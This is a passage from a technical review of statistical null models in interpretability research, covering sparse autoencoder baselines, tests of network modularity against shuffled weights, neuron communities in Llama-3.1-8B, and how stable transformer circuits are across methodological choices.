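Heap and colleagues also ask why a random network should have sparse structure for an SAE to find. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Az, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of A are the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix R, the result is Rx = (RA)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can find the same sparse description.

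Real layers include a non-linear step, so the team also tested small random networks with one. These networks preserved sparse structure and seemed to create some of their own. Their outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when the inputs were sparse. The team leaves open which effect matters more in language models. The control suggests that preserving sparse structure is essential to the interpretability scores, because the scores fell to about chance once a word no longer had a consistent embedding.

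Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. No single token in the record of a game corresponds to a position with a knight fork, so a network has to compute it. In language, by contrast, the random baseline is high partly because single words already carry so much meaning.

### A trained network with a partly random SAE

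Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE in full. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and fixed part of the SAE at random values. The first null model measures how well latents score when the network has learned nothing, and the second measures how well they score when the SAE can't freely learn the best directions or activation patterns. If a partly random SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, the network may still have learned a great deal, but the scores are no evidence that the ordinary SAE found the units the network uses.

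Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, and counted how many of the true directions had a closely matching latent.

| Frequency of the features | Explained variance | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | TopK |
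|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | About 67% for the three | Almost none recovered | 99.9% recovered |
| From very rare to common | About 71% for all four | 7% to 9% recovered | 43% recovered |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its inputs well even when almost all of its directions are wrong. TopK's success in the same setting shows that the correct features could be recovered from the data, although the other designs failed to recover them.

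The second setting is more realistic, and the failure there is less severe than the percentages suggest, because the recovered features were almost all among the most common. At the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that found only these would describe typical data fairly well but miss most rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about. The artificial data are also crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs the team trained on a language model typically used one latent for every 14 dimensions. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

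For the tests on real activations, the team used layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and SAEs with 73,728 or 131,072 latents. In an SAE, the encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder gives the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The team restricted these parts in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
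- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine when a latent is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

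These figures combine the best results of different baselines. The table shows the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

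The headline score for probing came from the frozen decoder baseline, and the headline score for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder baseline. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. With five latents, the trained SAE beat every baseline by at least five points.

The team also tested the differences statistically, with three seeds for each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal. The baselines are more accurately described as surprisingly close to the trained SAE than as matching it. Their closeness is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a good score as proof of a meaningful latent.

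### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is much freer than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions a random r is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so u can point almost straight at the feature, and d will then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

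In the paper's own results, explained variance and editing scores depend on this freedom. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which shortens the free part from 0.6 to 0.31, lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. With the same kind of random start and no freedom, the scores were 0.43 and 0.56. The soft-frozen SAE's success at editing therefore depends largely on what its decoder learned. Probing scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.67.

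Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this and is still trained in both decoder baselines, so the frozen encoder is the stricter null model for these two scores. It did noticeably worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The frozen decoder in the table also contained some information from the network, because the team drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, its probing score was 0.67.

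Korznikov and colleagues attribute some of the probing results to the number of latents, since a few out of tens of thousands will correlate with any concept by chance. These correlations differ from the chance correlations in the untrained BERT, because the probes are tested on new examples, and a coincidence in the training examples would not carry over. But a random direction can have a real, though weak, relation to the concept. The closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with any given direction in this space, according to the formula for the best of M candidates. Averaging a latent's activity over a whole text may make even such a weak relation useful. More data would only make the estimate of this relation more precise, so a researcher needs a baseline with equally many latents to see how much of a score such relations explain.

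Having many latents probably helps even more in editing, where a training procedure chooses which latents to copy. Like distributed alignment search, this procedure selects whatever has the right effect. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. When a baseline comes close to a trained SAE on this layer, it mainly shows that the test leaves little room for their scores to differ.

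A similar problem affects the conclusion about TopK. Because frozen versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real networks. But if the usual scores don't measure whether an SAE found the true features, they aren't evidence that TopK failed to find them.

### Better scores and steadier ones

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. It repeatedly scored the same latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions or the wording of the descriptions. On all four scoring methods tested, these choices together accounted for more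 of the variation in the scores than the design of the SAE did.

Fuzzing, the main method in the work by Heap and colleagues, was unreliable under every change tested. Reliability here is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents. Paraphrasing the descriptions alone gave a share of about 0.25 for fuzzing, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two models, so fuzzing scores depend a good deal on wording. Fuzzing's unreliability can't fully explain the random-network results, though, because detection also gave similar scores for trained and random networks.

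When the texts were redrawn at random, the reliability of detection scores fell to 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus, and the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were fairly stable, so a researcher can learn something from comparing them, but if she picks out the highest-scoring latents for a paper, she is choosing largely by luck. To judge which individual latents to trust, she needs a null for each one, such as the knockoffs that statisticians developed for selecting among many variables.

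Interpretability scores also only weakly predict how useful latents are for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared each SAE's interpretability score with how well its latents could steer the model's writing towards a concept. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when the team selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions.

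Scores based on human labels may be more informative, as they were in the comparison on Pythia-1B. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested this for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. It compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only its own scores for matching latents to labelled concepts and a measure called TAPAScore clearly separated the trained SAEs from both. Such scores can only assess concepts already labelled, but researchers often use SAEs to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

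## Partitions into modules tested against shuffled networks

Researchers who look for modules divide a network's own neurons, rather than SAE latents, into groups that they hope do separate parts of its work. A clustering algorithm will divide any network into groups, even one with random weights, so a partition is evidence of modules only if the same algorithm finds a worse partition in a null model.

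### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Stephen Casper, the critic of *Zoom In*, was one of the lead authors. The paper represents each network as a graph whose nodes are neurons. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, the nodes are whole channels.

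For a group of neurons X, let vol(X) be the sum of its neurons' edge weights and W(X, rest) the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group. The *normalised cut* of a partition into k groups is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Each term in the n-cut is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. A low n-cut means the groups are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other.

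In a small example, neurons a₁ and a₂ both feed into b₁ and b₂. The weights from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂ are 3, and the other two weights are 1. Each neuron's edges have a total weight of 4, so any pair has a volume of 8. With the groups {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}, the edges between groups have a total weight of 2, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives an n-cut of 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5.

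The lowest possible n-cut for this network is 0.5, and shuffling the weights shows whether that is unusually low. There are six ways to place two 3s and two 1s on the four edges. The best n-cut is 0.5 in two of them and 1.07 in the other four. A third of the shuffled networks therefore divide as well as the original, so its score is no evidence of unusual structure.

A large network has too many partitions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used *spectral clustering*, which finds a good partition but not necessarily the best. The algorithm computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights and uses them to give each neuron k coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard method then groups neurons that are close together.

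### Trained networks and their shuffles

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, reclustered the network after each shuffle, and compared the n-cuts. Shuffling preserves the distribution of weights in each layer, which matters because any unevenness in the weights makes a network easier to divide. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles has a p-value of 1/51, so about one network in 50 would get this result by chance.

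They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), using several methods to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights. They measured each network before and after *pruning*, which removed 90% of the weights.

| Networks | Training | Beat all 50 shuffles |
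|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | No penalty, with or without dropout | 40 of 40 |
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | L2 penalty | 7 of 20 |
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | L1 penalty | 0 of 20 |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | L2 penalty, before pruning | 10 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | All other settings | 3 of 70 |
| Mid-sized convolutional, photographs | Dropout and pruning, with or without L2 penalty | 9 of 10 |
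| Mid-sized convolutional, photographs | All other settings | 1 of 40 |

Chance can't explain 40 out of 40, but 3 of 70 and 1 of 40 are about what it would produce. The table groups the settings by their results, which makes the pattern look tidier than anyone could have predicted. The safest conclusion is that some ways of training produce networks that divide into modules unusually well, and that this depends heavily on the architecture and the penalty.

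Some networks failed the test by a wide margin. Pruned digit networks with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffles. These networks were much harder to divide than chance would predict, but a one-sided test counts this as an ordinary failure.

Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, comparing each with 100 shuffles. Five had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, and the sixth had a p-value of 0.02. Some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318 against an average of 6.375 for its shuffles, a difference of less than 1% but dozens of standard deviations.

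A further experiment suggests that the structure comes from learning and not from the training procedure itself. When Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on more randomly labelled random images than the networks could memorise, none of 40 pruned networks was more modular than all its shuffles. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more modular than their shuffles.

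### The number of groups and the networks left out

Filan and colleagues repeated part of the work with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups, using 320 shuffles for each of 40 pruned networks. With 4, 7 and 10 groups, between 37 and 40 of the networks scored better than all their shuffles, but with two groups none did. They conjectured that their results hold for any number of groups that is not too small.

The test with two groups probably failed because the algorithm split trained and shuffled networks in the same way, with the early layers in one group and the later layers in the other. Any layered network can be split like this, and the n-cut of the split depends only on the total weight in each layer, which shuffling within layers doesn't change. If weights had the same average size in every layer, splitting these networks between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close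 to the trained networks' averages of 0.31 to 0.33. If the algorithm was finding this split, the result is weak evidence against modules, because the test could hardly have detected them.

Another choice depended on the results. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues thought this did not reflect the structure of the network as a whole, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. They disclosed this but did not give a threshold or say how many networks they discarded. The exclusion affected only networks with an L2 penalty, and it probably worked against their main claim because it removed networks that looked unusually easy to divide. A fixed rule, applied equally to the shuffled networks, would have avoided this problem.

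An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, all ten clothing networks and seven of ten digit networks were easier to divide than every shuffle, but only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was, and five of those ten were harder to divide than every shuffle. With dropout, nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks were easier to divide than every shuffle. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak classifiers, with about 42% accuracy on shrunken grey images, and the 2021 version tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 instead. Those also failed the test without dropout, so the change of architecture did not hide the problem.

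The two versions report different results for networks that had learned nothing. In the 2020 version, which used four groups and 320 shuffles, 4 of 20 networks trained for 1,000 passes through random data beat every shuffle, though far fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. The 2020 version called this result somewhat ambiguous. The 2021 version, which used 12 groups and 50 shuffles, found no such networks among 20. The conclusion that modules come only from learning was therefore less secure with four groups than with 12.

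### Random graphs also divide well

Network scientists met the same problem with *modularity*, the most popular score for partitions. For a graph with m edges it is

Q = sum over groups of [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

where eᵢ is the number of edges inside group i and dᵢ is the total number of edge ends attached to its nodes. The second term is roughly the share of edges that would fall inside the group if the edges were random but each node kept its number of connections. A score of zero therefore seems to mean "no better than chance".

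A high modularity score indicates that a network has communities if the partition was chosen in advance, but not if it is the best of many partitions. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews what is known about the highest score that random graphs can reach. If nodes have about one connection each on average, the highest score is close to the upper limit of 1, because the graph consists of small, disconnected pieces. In large random graphs where every node has exactly three connections, the highest score is almost certainly at least 0.667. The best partition of a well-known network of friendships among 62 dolphins scores 0.529. The dolphins have about five connections each, which makes a high score harder to reach, so comparing the scores alone would wrongly suggest that the random graph is the one with communities.

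McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing an optimised partition with a random partition of the same graph. When nodes are assigned to k groups at random, an edge falls inside a group with probability 1/k, and the terms that modularity subtracts add up to at least 1/k, so the expected score is below zero for every graph. Almost any optimised partition will score higher, even on a graph with no communities. The right comparison is with optimised partitions of random graphs.

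Filan and colleagues made the right comparison, since they clustered every shuffled network afresh. Their figures also show how misleading the other comparison would have been. Assigning neurons to 12 groups at random would give an n-cut of about 11. For pruned digit networks trained with dropout, the n-cut averaged 9.25 in the shuffled networks and 8.35 in the trained ones. About two-thirds of the trained networks' improvement over a random partition therefore also appeared in the shuffled networks.

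The score of random graphs may also explain the strange result with L1 penalties. This penalty leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones. After shuffling, the large weights form something like a sparse random graph, which splits easily into pieces. In the trained network, the large weights presumably have to form paths from input to output.

The shuffled networks are not a perfect null model. Modularity takes each node's number of connections into account, but shuffling evens out neurons' total connection weights. A trained network might therefore score better than its shuffles partly because some of its neurons are much more strongly connected than others. Filan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by shuffling only the non-zero weights of a few pruned networks, which preserves the pattern of connections. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffles, but the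 gap was smaller, especially for networks trained with dropout.

### Whether the groups do anything

An n-cut describes only the wiring. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the groups also have distinct functions. They split each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. A group is *important* if ablating it lowers accuracy a lot. It is *coherent* if its neurons seem to respond to the same thing. They measured coherence in three ways, including how strongly a single artificial image could excite the whole group.

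Hod and colleagues gave each group a percentile p among its random counterparts, with low values for the most important or coherent groups. To combine the percentiles for a network, they averaged −log p over its groups. This average would be about 0.98 if the groups were no better than random sets. They converted the average to a p-value with Fisher's method. When they had trained five copies of a network, they averaged the five p-values and compared the result with the average of five random numbers between 0 and 1. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the experiments to control the false discovery rate.

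The combined score for importance ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, above 0.98 in every case. But the average group was more important than its random counterparts in only 7 of the 20. In a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, one method gave a combined score of 1.50 even though the typical group did only about half as much damage as random sets.

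Both can be true because the logarithm gives heavy weight to a few very low percentiles. The clustering probably puts some crucial neurons in one group and some nearly useless ones in another, while random sets mix the two. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they want a way to find groups worth studying. The result is weaker evidence that the partition as a whole divides the network by function.

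The groups did well on coherence when it was measured with a single image that excites the group, but badly when it was measured by whether ablation harms some classes more than others. On the second measure, the average group was less specific than random sets in all 20 combinations. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups respond to features of the image rather than to particular classes.

The warning from network science applies only partly to Hod and colleagues' comparison of an optimised partition with random sets of neurons, because the algorithm did not optimise importance or coherence. It does apply to the half of the partitions that they made by grouping neurons with correlated activity, since such neurons will naturally respond to the same image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, these partitions scored 2.34 and 2.67 for coherence, against 1.46 and 1.00 for partitions based on weights.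 The tests show that a partition contains some information about what neurons do in a given network. Clustering an untrained network and measuring the coherence of its groups would show how much of that information training produced.

Redundancy is another possible explanation. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, optimised modularity in the hidden layers of 249 small digit classifiers and 500 untrained ones. Dropout raised modularity dramatically, contrary to their expectation, because it made neurons behave like near-copies of each other. This may be why dropout helped so much in the work by Filan and colleagues. A set of near-copies is a module only in a weak sense. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy can't be the full explanation because networks trained without dropout also had important groups. Their evidence on coherence in those networks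 is unusable because its table repeats the figures from the ablation table, apparently by mistake.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when a network divides into modules better than its shuffled versions do, the partition the algorithm returns may be one of very many with nearly the same score. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) explain why in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*. In a graph made of k similar, loosely connected groups, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k². With 20 groups the drop is at most 0.005, so a partition with one or two mergers scores almost as well as the best one.

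The number of such alternatives grows exponentially with the number of groups. If k groups form a chain with one link between neighbours, each of the k − 1 links can either separate two groups or join them, which gives 2 to the power k − 1 partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. More links between groups allow even more combinations. It is therefore harder to say which partition is right when a network has more modules.

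Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the chemical reaction network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. When they kept only the nine largest groups of each partition and merged the rest, the average difference between partitions fell by just 0.05%. The partitions therefore disagreed mostly about the largest groups, which are the ones a biologist would want to interpret. Good and colleagues expect other scores to have the same problem.

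This does little to weaken the claim that trained networks divide better than shuffled ones, because that claim depends on the n-cut score, not on which neurons belong to which group. It matters more for Hod and colleagues, who examine particular groups. Their tests are valid for the partition they used, but another partition with almost the same n-cut might have led them to identify different neurons as important. Neither study reports how well the groups agree when the clustering is repeated, although Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable in the ImageNet networks and increased the number of random starts from 10 to 100.

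Lange and colleagues grouped the same neurons in neural networks by eight measures of similarity, which they had predicted would be broadly consistent. Measures based on how neurons respond to inputs mostly agreed with each other, as did measures based on how neurons affect outputs, but the two kinds agreed little with each other.

A partition can also pass a significance test yet have little practical use. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked components of Llama-family language models according to the skills they support and looked for communities among them. The communities differed significantly in their skills, which is unsurprising because skills determined the links. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a skill did not give clearly better accuracy than fine-tuning a random set of components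 of the same size.

### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) use clustering only to propose groups. They then test each group by ablation on new text instead of relying on a partition score.

Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and, for each prompt, estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They built a graph connecting neurons that were influential on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the graph at six resolutions, from coarse to fine, and pooled the resulting communities of up to 128 neurons.

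They tested the communities on ten million further prompts. The tests use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far an intervention moves the model's predicted probabilities and is zero if nothing changes. For a given set of layers, a community has to pass three tests on the same prompt:

- Ablating the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
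- Ablating all MLP neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are influential on most kinds of text, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Ablating everything in those layers except the community and those few neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

With six resolutions pooled, at least one community passed on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single resolution. Shilov and colleagues chose the six from 14 by their coverage of the evaluation prompts. This did not inflate the result, because the same six were also best on the discovery prompts, and using all 14 would have raised coverage only to 10.4%.

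A more serious concern is that each community gets many chances to pass. Shilov and colleagues listed the layers where a community has neurons and tested every run of consecutive entries in that list. The community passed if any run did. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs, and one with neurons in 15 layers has 120. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of passing by coincidence, the community's overall chance would be about 2% with 21 runs and 11% with 120. The runs overlap, so the real increase is smaller, but the tests also cover thousands of communities. In addition, a single dominant neuron could be enough for a community to pass in one layer.

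A random baseline can measure the combined effect of all this. Shilov and colleagues report one in an appendix, from a smaller experiment with one million discovery prompts. They took the communities that had passed on at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer. Each shuffled community kept its size and its layers, so it had as many chances to pass as before. The shuffled communities covered 2.91% of prompts, and the real ones covered 9.94%.

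Coincidence and individually powerful neurons can therefore account for up to about three-tenths of the coverage, and the other seven percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together. The baseline is fairly demanding because it reuses neurons from successful communities. The choice of influence score also matters a great deal, since communities built from the neurons with the largest activations, regardless of their effect on the output, covered only 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled ones.

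Shilov and colleagues report only one shuffled set, although with so many communities and prompts another shuffle would probably give a similar figure. They also give no shuffled baseline for their stricter results, in which one community passes across at least four layers (8.7% of prompts) or at least twelve (3.3%). Shuffled communities would presumably meet these criteria much less often, so the real ones may have a larger advantage there.

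By the standards of network science, a full null model would also require repeating the clustering on a graph with no real communities. If all 430,080 neurons were independent and equally likely to be influential, several thousand of the 92 billion pairs would still pass the threshold for an edge by chance. These edges would form a graph of mostly isolated pairs, and random graphs of this kind have a modularity close to 1. Only a test such as ablation could show that the paired neurons do nothing together.

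The most convincing single result concerns six neurons, in six layers, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Keeping only those six neurons and four generally influential ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

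Even here, exactly which neurons belong to the community is partly arbitrary, as with the one-node circuits in the two-pathway network. On 100 prompts where the community had passed, keeping only two of its six neurons preserved the prediction almost as well as keeping all six, and removing any one neuron made hardly any difference.

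## Circuits found under different defensible settings

The edges of a circuit can be partly arbitrary too, because they depend on choices the researcher makes before the search returns any results. A colleague could reasonably make most of those choices differently.

### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The usual test case is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The researcher starts with a clean prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". She pairs it with a corrupted prompt that has the same form but three unrelated names, and therefore no right answer. She measures the model's preference by the *logit difference* Y, the raw score the model gives "Mary" minus the one it gives "John".

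She then scores each edge e by its effect on Y:

S(e) = Y(clean prompt, with e carrying its value from the corrupted prompt) − Y(clean prompt)

An edge that helps the model find the right name has a negative score. Computing S exactly takes about two runs of the model for every edge and every pair of prompts, or 65 million runs for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs. Most researchers therefore use *attribution patching*, which multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient of Y, the rate at which Y changes with the edge's value. A few runs are enough to estimate every score, but the estimates are accurate only if Y changes roughly in a straight line between the two values. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points in between.

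Next she combines the scores across prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for this task and noted that larger ones are generally more faithful but harder to interpret. A slower method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time.

Finally, she cuts every edge outside the circuit and checks how much of the preference is left:

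faithfulness = 100 × Y(circuit) / Y(whole model)

Every step leaves her some freedom.

| Step | Choices |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Which templates and names, how many, and whether to corrupt them with new names or with random noise |
| Graph | Whole components or single edges, and whether to treat each token position separately |
| Scoring | Exact effects or one of several gradient estimates |
| Combining | Sum, mean or median over prompts |
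| Cutting an edge | Replace its value with the corrupted one, an average or zero |
| Size | A minimum effect, a number of edges or a target faithfulness |
| Evaluation | Logit difference, probability, accuracy or the whole output distribution |

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven well-known studies used the same methods. They then re-evaluated the best-known circuit for the name task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Wang's team had reported a faithfulness of 87%, measured by cutting whole components, replacing their values with averages, and treating token positions separately.

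When Miller and colleagues cut single edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the whole model did. Replacing values with corrupted ones rather than averages lowered the scores, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name higher than the right one.

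The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers can even depend on whether the average over prompts is taken before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, presumably because that difference was close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

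Some of this variation comes from different definitions of the correct circuit rather than from error. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that has a known program compiled into its weights, so nobody has to guess the correct circuit. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. An earlier study had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and three automatic methods had failed to recover the correct circuits fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the kind of replacement the methods used, all three recovered it perfectly.

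How researchers cut edges therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain. If they replace the values on cut edges with averages over similar sentences, a circuit for the name task only has to pick the right name, but if they use zeros, it also has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Two researchers who choose differently may both be right, as long as neither claims to have found the only circuit for the task.

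The faithfulness target can also reverse a comparison between models, so a paper that reports only one target could reach a different conclusion depending on which it chose. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a normally trained model with an adversarially trained one on the name task. The normal model needed the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, and the two tied at 80% to 85%. At 95%, the normal model needed 16,000 edges, while the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

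### Resampling the prompts

Even with every setting fixed, the result depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. When they computed exact edge scores for each prompt in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

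They then measured how much this affects the finished circuit. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (*bootstrapping*) and repeated the whole search on each. They compared pairs of circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. The tasks were the name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

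The average overlap was 0.56. On the name task, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and under 0.40 in both Llama models. Two circuits of 20 edges with an overlap of 0.67 share 16 edges. The overlap was 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where most of the circuits compared across settings had only one edge. Without that case, the average is 0.50.

Llama's bootstrapped circuits for the name task gave a different answer from the whole model on about two-thirds of prompts. They were therefore poor explanations of the model, and their low overlap is less troubling than it would be among good explanations. In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed from the model on only 11% of prompts, so their overlap of 0.67 is more informative.

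Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one gradient method gave a circuit of 20 edges and another gave a circuit of 5, with a Jaccard index of 0.04. Their error rates were 11% and 10%, too close to choose between them on performance. But when Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the date task, 330 searches together selected only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher who reports only such recurring edges is probably making a more reliable claim than one who reports a whole circuit.

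Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task, the one with a perfect score, would pass. They distinguish this instability, which better estimates or more prompts might reduce, from non-identifiability.

### Running every combination

Researchers have already reached conflicting results in this way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks multiply the elements of a mathematical group. A third paper, in 2025, found that both explanations were partly right but that the methods used had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where people can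 attach replications and criticisms to published work, partly because it took a separate paper to resolve the contradiction.

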